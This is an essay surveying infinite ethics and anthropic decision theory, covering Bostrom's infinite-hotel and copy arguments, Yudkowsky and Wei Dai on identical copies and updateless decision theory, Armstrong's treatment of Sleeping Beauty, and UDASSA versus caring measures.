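Carlsmith's impression is that most writers keep the Pareto principle. Askell (2018) defends it at length in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*. Keeping it means that some rearrangements must count as improvements or losses. Bostrom illustrates this with an infinite hotel where two out of every three guests are happy. The manager could move guests between rooms so that only one in three rooms has a happy guest. On the growing-regions rule, the hotel is now worse, although no guest is any less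 happy. That is awkward for utilitarians, who have traditionally held that it doesn't matter where people live.

We can keep a weaker form of the second principle, limited to rearrangements of finitely many people. Ord's method satisfies both this and the Pareto principle. But Ord cites proofs that any ranking that satisfies both must either leave some worlds unranked or depend on a choice that nobody can spell out, such as the choice of an ultrafilter. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others.

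Carlsmith points to a simpler answer for the rescue: judge an act by how much good it adds and ignore how much there already is. In his words, "Size of drop, not size of bucket." Bostrom considers a similar rule and objects that it would oblige us to do good even when doing so doesn't make the world better. That objection has little force for anyone who accepts the Pareto principle, which implies that the rescue does make the world better. Bostrom's other objection is harder to answer. We can't entirely rule out that our acts affect infinitely many people, in which case the amount of good they add may, like the total, be infinite or undefined.

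### Judging what all the copies do

Bostrom also proposes judging what all of a person's exact copies do, instead of what one of them does. He calls the copies taken together "YOU". An infinite universe plausibly contains infinitely many copies of the passer-by, and if they are spread roughly evenly, their rescues raise the average value per region. If there were one copy in every trillion regions, which is far more than we should expect, and each rescue added one unit of value, the average would rise by a trillionth of a unit, a tiny but nonzero amount.

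The proposal therefore works with the averages that failed earlier, but not with ordinary totals, which stay infinite or undefined even if infinitely many people act. Bostrom also describes a version that doesn't require exact copies. It evaluates moral rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them.

One argument for the proposal comes from evidential decision theory, on which the value of an act depends on what the act is evidence for, as well as on what it causes. The passer-by's decision is evidence that the copies decide the same way. Carlsmith applies this to someone choosing between a $5,000 donation that saves a life and a family holiday. On this view, donating saves infinitely many lives and forgoes infinitely many holidays. Comparing averages would let the donor weigh the lives against the holidays. Causal decision theorists reject this use of evidence, although Bostrom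 notes that they could adopt the proposal as a purely moral rule.

Bostrom sees a further advantage in that ordinary kindness would now have infinite stakes, so it could outweigh far-fetched schemes for producing infinite good. But this works only if we ignore even larger infinities, which could outweigh kindness. He concludes that "all the cures we have examined have serious side effects".

### When everything happens anyway

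Infinite totals would cause paralysis even if no two people were alike. Recurrence adds a different worry. In an infinite universe, every physically possible finite history happens somewhere. In *Every History*, Knutzen gives the example of Ayumi, a person you could easily help. Suppose two thirds of the people very like you, in situations very like yours, help their Ayumi. Your decision changes neither that fraction nor which histories occur. Knutzen argues that it settles only which kind of history you are in. Someone who cares equally about every place in the universe then seems to have no reason to care what happens here.

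Knutzen doesn't conclude that you may leave Ayumi without help. One response is that our duty to promote value covers only the part of the universe we can affect. Another is that we owe people help and respect because of what they are, not because helping them improves the universe.

The argument relies on describing the world by the kinds of history it contains and how common they are. If we count individual people instead, helping Ayumi means one more person gets help, and the good luck of someone like her elsewhere is no substitute for helping her. The next three arguments also depend on whether we count kinds or instances.

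Yudkowsky applies recurrence to births in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. Deciding not to have a child normally means that a possible person never exists, but in a Big World that person is born somewhere anyway. Having more children here at the cost of everyone's standard of living therefore creates no one who wouldn't have existed otherwise. It only means that more of those children's births happen in places where life is worse. Yudkowsky concludes that people already here have a much stronger claim on our help than people not yet born here.

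Yudkowsky tests this with a universe where 999 babies are born in happy regions for every one born in an unhappy region. If the happy regions instead had ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, the share born in happy regions would rise from 99.9% to 99.99%. He thinks this change would be a mistake, although he says he is unsure whether the whole argument makes sense.

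Several commenters thought the argument proved too much, because if every possible life happens at least once, and that is all that matters, then nothing we do matters. The economist Robin Hanson asked how Yudkowsky could change the proportion of his future selves who are happy if nobody could change the chance of his existing. Yudkowsky replied that we may be unable to change whether a mind exists but able to change how much of it exists, or how much of it has each possible future. He calls this quantity "reality-fluid" to remind himself how confused he is about it.

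The reply weakens the original argument because, as Hanson pointed out, if minds can exist to a greater or lesser degree, we can want more minds to exist to a greater degree, and creating people has value again. Carl Shulman added that if only the proportions within each person's set of copies matter, rare kinds of people are the easiest to help, because a few extra copies shift their proportions a long way. The people around us are probably common kinds, so we would neglect them. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes quantum immortality, the idea that a person's experience never ends.

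Yudkowsky's better defence, which doesn't require reality-fluid, is that he values new lives partly for their variety, and a Big World already has plenty of it. He asks whether Hanson, given a thousand times the resources, would rather be a thousand times richer or have a thousand versions of himself who each see a speck of dust in a slightly different place. If extra lives are worth less when they closely resemble existing ones, improving the lives of people already alive matters more by comparison. This is a claim about value, and people who value each happy life equally can reject it.

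### Is a second copy worth as much as the first?

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, tests this kind of claim on copies that don't differ at all. Suppose that all of humanity lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in perfect step on separate servers. The organisation that runs them is almost out of money. It can

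- keep one copy running for certain and shut down the other 99, or
- bet its remaining money, with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 copies and a 99% chance of losing them all.

Either choice leaves one surviving copy in expectation, since 1% of 100 is one. Someone who gives every copy full value should therefore be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain, because extra identical copies seem to add little value as long as one survives.

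A commenter suggested that this is just ordinary caution about risk. Another replied that caution about money makes sense because the first $100 is worth more to us than the last, and that we would need a similar reason to think the first copy is worth more than the hundredth, which is the point in dispute.

A third commenter defended indifference by supposing that someone else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. The safe option then leaves 51 copies, and the gamble leaves 51 on average. Indifference looks more reasonable when there is no danger of losing every copy, and in a Big World there never is, because there are always more copies elsewhere. The commenter still thought both options better than switching off every server and spending the money on a good time. Someone who thinks one surviving copy is enough has no such reason to object to the shutdown, since copies elsewhere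 would survive it.

Bostrom's *Quantity of Experience* argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, so the second adds just as much experience as the first. He calls this view Duplication. On the opposing view, Unification, the two brains share one experience. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of their tortured brain already existed somewhere.

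Unification would mean that we could never cause any pain or pleasure in an infinite universe, because every possible human brain state almost certainly exists there already. It would also undermine Bostrom's account of how measurements of the cosmic background temperature can be evidence of its true value. Each possible experience would occur exactly once, so observers would see a reading of 2.7 K no more often if the true temperature were 2.7 K than if it were 3.1 K.

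Bostrom also offers a way to count minds inside a machine. In his example, every wire and component of a computer is split lengthwise while it runs a mind. The number of experiences doubles when insulation first separates the halves, even before they move apart, because each half could then respond to different inputs without the other. Duplicating small components isn't enough if their outputs keep merging. This suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's question about one mind on three processors. There are three streams of experience if the processors run independently, but perhaps only one if the machine constantly combines their results.

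Bostrom's argument is about how much experience there is. In the comments, Dai asks whether two identical streams of experience might still be worth less than twice as much as one. They might, but in an infinite universe this view leads back to paralysis. If each extra copy adds less value than the one before, and infinitely many already exist, another adds nothing, so causing a pain that someone else has already felt would be harmless. Anyone who shares Dai's preference in the case of the servers needs a reason why distant copies don't count in the same way as copies on the next server.

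Dai sees this difficulty but has no solution. Most of us mind dying here even if copies of us live on in other quantum branches or other possible worlds, but we shouldn't much mind if one surviving copy is enough. Dai observes that the thought of copies surviving comforts us less when they are in other branches, and less still when they are in other possible worlds, and that we have no theory of why. The case of the servers also involves only copies that never diverge. A drowning child and a copy who reaches the bank have different experiences once someone pulls only one of them out, so even a complete account of identical copies wouldn't show that the drowned child's death matters less.

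## One decision made by countless copies: how should they choose?

In *Shock Level 5*, Roko uses the example of biting into a chocolate bar to show how strange choice becomes in a Big World, where everything happens somewhere. Anyone who takes the bite has infinitely many continuations, and in some of them the bar turns into a hamster. Whatever you choose, near-copies of you elsewhere choose the options you rejected, so every victory and every defeat happens anyway. This makes it unclear what you have left to decide.

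A natural first approach treats each of your continuations as equally likely to be you, so a hamster in one continuation out of a trillion is a one-in-a-trillion risk. A commenter on the post, evidently Wei Dai, recalls spending a lot of time in the late 1990s trying to make this idea work. Another commenter suggests why it fails. If a machine turns you into 100 copies at once, you have a 1% chance of becoming any one of them. If it turns you into two copies and then turns one of those into 99, you have a 50% chance of becoming the copy it left alone, although both procedures end with 100 people.

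Dai moved on to UDASSA, which gives each observer-moment a weight that falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that picks it out. He later moved to updateless decision theory (UDT), to which puzzles about observers and copies had first led him. He worked out many of these ideas on a mailing list.

### Choosing for every copy at once

Dai's 2009 statement of UDT, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats an agent as a program, S, and a decision as the program's output.

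1. The input X is everything the agent remembers and perceives. The output Y is what it does.
2. A possible world is a larger program that runs S at one or more points. Each copy of the agent is one of those points.
3. If S returns Y on input X, it does so at every point in every world where it receives X.
4. For each possible Y, the agent works out how all the worlds would go.
5. It gives each world a weight and picks the Y with the highest weighted sum of value.

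Step 4 is difficult because S is a fixed program, so only one output is mathematically possible, yet the agent has to work out what would follow from other outputs. Dai assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition" and says that how it should work is an open problem.

Dai later revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

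EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

Here E is one possible history of all the worlds together, U(E) is its value, and M(*f*, E) is the probability that E would happen if the agent followed *f*. Suppose two copies wake in rooms marked 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they press different buttons. If they choose separately for each input, they have no way to coordinate, but they win if they follow the policy "left in room 1, right in room 2".

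The theory is updateless because the agent never discards the worlds that its observations rule out. In Counterfactual Mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100, and on tails it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses money. But before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent pays.

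In ordinary cases the best policy gives the same answers as updating. Dai imagines an agent predicting draws from an urn of five red and five white balls, with a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which after two reds is 3/8, the same as Bayes's theorem gives. The same reasoning applies to the background temperature if we have some way of weighting observers. With the invented figures used earlier, the policy "on reading 2.7 K, act on T1" leads one observer in a hundred to act correctly if T1 is true, and one in a billion to act wrongly if T2 is true.

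This also answers Roko's worry. Near-copies who choose differently from you must be running a different program or receiving a different input. Your choice settles what everyone with your program and input does, and in Knutzen's example those copies are among the people who do or don't help Ayumi.

Some commenters on Roko's post still felt something was missing. One said that saving the last eight billion humans matters more than saving eight billion out of infinitely many, just as saving the last fifty pandas matters more than saving fifty out of 100,000. Another replied that the decision saves eight billion people in each of infinitely many worlds. The first commenter answered that humanity would survive somewhere whatever anyone did. This is true, and UDT doesn't change it.

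### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom devised a thought experiment, the Presumptuous Philosopher, as an objection to it. In it, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion times as many. As they prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely.

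A smaller version shows what UDT makes of this. Theories A and B have equal weight. If A is true there is one copy of you, and if B is true there are 1,000. Each copy may take a bet that wins 1 if B is true and loses *c* if A is true. By SIA, your probability for B is 1,000/1,001. A UDT agent keeps the weights at one half each and asks what happens if every copy accepts:

- Adding up over copies, the bet is worth ½ × 1,000 − ½ × *c*, so the agent accepts when *c* is below 1,000.
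- Averaging over copies, it is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × *c*, so the agent accepts when *c* is below 1.

Someone who updates by SIA and thinks only of their own winnings would also accept up to 1,000. The disagreement about B's probability has become a disagreement about how much it matters that 1,000 copies win instead of one.

Dai had reached this conclusion on the mailing list before he formulated UDT. In his version, the larger theory implies a trillion identical copies, and the experiment costs each of them a dollar. Depending on one's view of identical copies, the trillion losses could be anywhere from one to a trillion times as bad as a single loss, and the probability one should act on varies accordingly. He suggested that the philosopher seems not to deserve a Nobel Prize because most of us think the losses are far less than a trillion times as bad. Dai later preferred to be certain of keeping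 one simulated copy of humanity, which fits the same view of copies.

Extra observers affect the decision only if they face the bet too. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that if each universe contains only one presumptuous philosopher, the number of other observers makes no difference. Under SIA, an observer is more likely to exist in the larger universe but less likely to be the philosopher there, and the two effects cancel.

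### How the copies value one another

Armstrong presents anthropic decision theory as UDT applied to such problems. It uses the probability an outsider would give each world, the links between the copies' decisions, and the agent's values. His main case is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can pay £*x* for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails.

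If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, buying the coupon is worth ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, so she should buy below £2/3, as someone using SIA would. If she averages over them, buying is worth ½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, so she should buy below £1/2, as someone using SSA would.

Selfishness is ambiguous. Suppose the coin decides whether the researchers create one person or two. Someone who cares only about this body gives no weight to a heads world in which the other person was created instead, so they buy at any price below £2/3. Someone who identifies with whichever matching mind exists buys only below £1/2. Armstrong says that a selfish presumptuous philosopher would bet at even odds, but by his own distinction that holds only for the second kind of selfishness.

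Averaging is ambiguous too, because it depends on who is counted. If Beauty averages over a population that includes many people outside the experiment, her price rises from £1/2 towards £2/3. SSA has a similar problem with reference classes, but here the question is whom Beauty cares about. Armstrong treats the Doomsday Argument similarly. Someone who wants to raise average welfare will prefer a bet that pays £1 if some unrelated event happens to one that pays £1 if humanity survives, even when the two events are equally probable, because a pound raises the average less in a larger population. Averaging alone produces this preference, which can look like a belief that extinction is near.

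In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) gets a different number by changing the prize. At each waking, Beauty chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random number generator succeeds, which it does with probability *p*. If a second chocolate that she will forget is worth as much as the first, she is indifferent when *p* is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, only the chance of at least one chocolate counts:

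½ = ½*p* + ½(1 − (1 − *p*)²)

This gives *p* ≈ 0.382. Matolcsi concludes that in such cases one should ask exactly what the bet is instead of looking for the probability.

A commenter on Dai's treatment of the philosopher complained that UDT corrects some mistakes but leaves the real question to an unspecified "preference". Dai replied that the connection is informative because anyone with firm views on SIA can learn what they imply about values, and vice versa. The commenter is right that UDT can't determine whether to add or average. Ordinary decision theory doesn't supply values either, but people don't expect values to settle how likely a theory of physics is.

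### The case for updating anyway

Anthony DiGiovanni defends the more common view in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). Combining evidential decision theory (EDT) with SIA seems to count the copies twice. In the bet on theories A and B, someone who gives B a probability of 1,000/1,001 and also adds up the winnings of 1,000 copies will accept any *c* below a million.

Critics argue that such a person can be led into a certain loss. DiGiovanni discusses an example from the philosopher Briggs. On Sunday, the researchers offer Beauty a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, they offer another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. By SIA, heads now has a probability of 1/3, and she knows that on tails she will accept twice, so she values the bet at ⅓ × (−$20) + ⅔ × $10 = 0. She expects to break even on each bet when it is offered, so adding a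 few cents to each makes her accept them all, and she ends up about $5 poorer however the coin landed.

DiGiovanni answers that if Beauty can commit on Sunday to refusing the later bet, she will. If she can't, then when she wakes she has reason to think tails more likely, and the plan she would have preferred on Sunday is no longer available. He also finds it bizarre to adjust one's beliefs about the world based on whether one is altruistic or which decision theory one accepts.

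Refusing to update can also go wrong. In another of his examples, God gives a red jacket to one of ten people if a coin lands heads, and to all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $(1 + *C*) on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting loses money on average unless *C* is at least 9. But someone who doesn't update on having a red jacket, and ignores the other nine people, will accept whenever *C* is above zero. So not updating gives the right policy only for people who consider how the others' choices are linked to their own and care about the results. UDT assumes this link for exact copies, but the decisions of ten real people may be only loosely correlated.

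A commenter, apparently Dai, raised a different objection. Agents who foresee such problems will change themselves to stop updating, and most later observer-moments will descend from those agents. It would be odd if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents were bound by their predecessors, and he wasn't. The commenter asked what would stop him from acting as if his fifteen-year-old self had resolved not to update. DiGiovanni saw no mistake for such a resolution to correct, since he no longer has that earlier perspective. They disagree about whether you should now follow a plan you would have made but didn't.

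### Where the weights come from

The bets so far involve finitely many copies and two theories that start out equal. With infinitely many copies on both theories, adding up gives infinity on each side, so Roko's agent needs weights that sum to one. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, also from 2009, Dai lists four things the weights on possible worlds could mean:

1. Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
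2. All of them are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how much reality fluid each one has.
4. All of them are real, and the weights express how much we care about each. This is a caring measure.

Every reading faces the difficulty that the weights have to be in place before we observe anything, when we know nothing that could favour one set over another. Dai leans towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, though he admits that this may only add another hard problem to those already labelled "values".

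UDASSA, which Matolcsi's later posts explain, is the best-developed version of the third reading. It gives a universe whose laws and starting conditions take *n* bits to describe a weight proportional to 2^−*n*. These weights alone don't keep totals finite. If for every *n* some *n*-bit universe contained 3^*n* planets, the weighted number of planets would grow as (3/2)^*n*. UDASSA therefore also divides each universe's weight among its moments, with a further factor of 2^−*k* for a moment that takes *k* more bits to locate.

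Matolcsi at first thought this made Boltzmann brains negligible, because they appear so rarely, in such long stretches of chaos, that locating one would take an enormous number of bits. A commenter pointed out a shorter method, which is to describe the ordinary brain and then add "find the first exact match in the later chaos". If the addition takes 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction, but thought a millionth small enough to ignore, since we can do little for our Boltzmann copies. The commenter added that in some programming languages Boltzmann brains would have shorter descriptions than ordinary brains, and that no amount of further evidence would reverse this.

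Matolcsi also discusses a revised version in which short programs specify probability distributions instead of single histories. This change removes the odd implication that apparently random quantum outcomes follow a hidden simple pattern. In the revised version, Boltzmann brains keep a noticeable share of the weight, but nearly all of them perceive chaos, so an orderly experience is strong evidence against being one.

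The worst problems come from the rule that easily described places matter more. A civilisation could increase its own weight by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, because "the people with the largest obelisk" is a short description. Others would try to build larger ones, and everyone would waste resources competing. People could also write out the program for an ideal world, with uploaded copies of themselves inside, and spread the text across the galaxies. The program would then be easy to locate, and the world it describes would count as substantially real even if nobody ran it.

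The choice of programming language is arbitrary as well. In some language, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a short program. The usual defence is that enough evidence outweighs the choice of language, but Matolcsi replies that he has to decide now whether to open the door. He also doubts that reality fluid means anything, because nobody walking to the far side of the room would notice if there were much less of it there.

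### Caring about worlds

With a caring measure, Matolcsi can decline to care more about people who own a large obelisk. Scott Garrabrant, whose view he discusses, goes further and drops the notion of existence. Garrabrant cares more about simple universes, so he makes the same decisions as someone who thinks they are more likely to exist. Matolcsi doesn't share that preference. He could as easily rank universes by how dramatic they are and give them weights of ½, ¼ and so on, which also add up to one.

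A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if no fact settles which worlds count, we shouldn't care only about those where everything turns out as we wish. Dai replied that you can't choose what you care about for convenience, any more than you can satisfy yourself by assigning infinite value to everything. He asked whether the commenter, on learning that all worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, they already care more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this was a good point. The argument shows that people don't weight worlds by their wishes, but not that doing so would be a mistake.

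Yudkowsky had raised a harder form of the problem a year earlier, in the comments on *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. If reality fluid were only a part of his values, he said, he could expect to win the lottery, and actually see it happen, by caring only about the copies of himself who win. He also wanted to explain why he finds himself in an orderly universe, and "I only care about people in orderly situations" doesn't explain it. Another commenter proposed that orderly experiences are common because specifying an orderly universe and finding a mind in it takes less information than specifying a mind from scratch. This is close to UDASSA, and the commenter accepted that people with arrows pointing at them might then be "more alive" than others.

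Matolcsi's account of expectation gives defenders of the caring measure a reply to Yudkowsky's objection. He says that to anticipate an event is to bet time on thinking about its consequences, and to be surprised is to lose such a bet. On this account, someone who cared only about winners would sensibly spend all their time planning how to use the prize, and there would be no further fact about what they should expect to see. This answers the objection as it applies to planning, but the objection also concerns what the copies see after the draw. If a million copies hold different tickets and one wins, 999,999 of them see a losing ticket, whatever any of them cares about. In an infinite world, a defender can answer that "most copies lose" already presupposes a measure, but in a finite world we can establish that most lose just by counting them.

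### Adding everything up without weights

*PSA*, a forum post from 2026, proposes doing without both reality fluid and a caring measure. It borrows the idea that infinity plus one can exceed infinity from Ord's work on hyperreal numbers. If so, we might get probabilities by adding up the occurrences of each possible next experience across all of reality and dividing each sum by the total. We could add up the effects of our actions in the same way.

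The post concedes that the total depends on the order of addition, and that the only principled order may come from a universal computer, as in UDASSA. That would bring back some preference for simplicity, and perhaps the obelisks that come with it. The proposal also lacks UDASSA's answer to Boltzmann brains.

A commenter objected that counting fails even for a biased coin. A quantum toss can give its two outcomes any probabilities, but counting one world for each makes them equally likely. The post's author replied that the sums could include integrals, and that within a single universe one should use whatever measure comes from quantum mechanics. The commenter disliked needing one method for universes and another for events inside them, because UDASSA covers both and can recover the quantum odds from enough observations. The author then said that the sum runs over all computations that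 produce one's observations, and that the answer depends on whether simple worlds recur often enough in that sum to dominate it. The commenter suspected that they don't, but nobody has worked out the sum yet.
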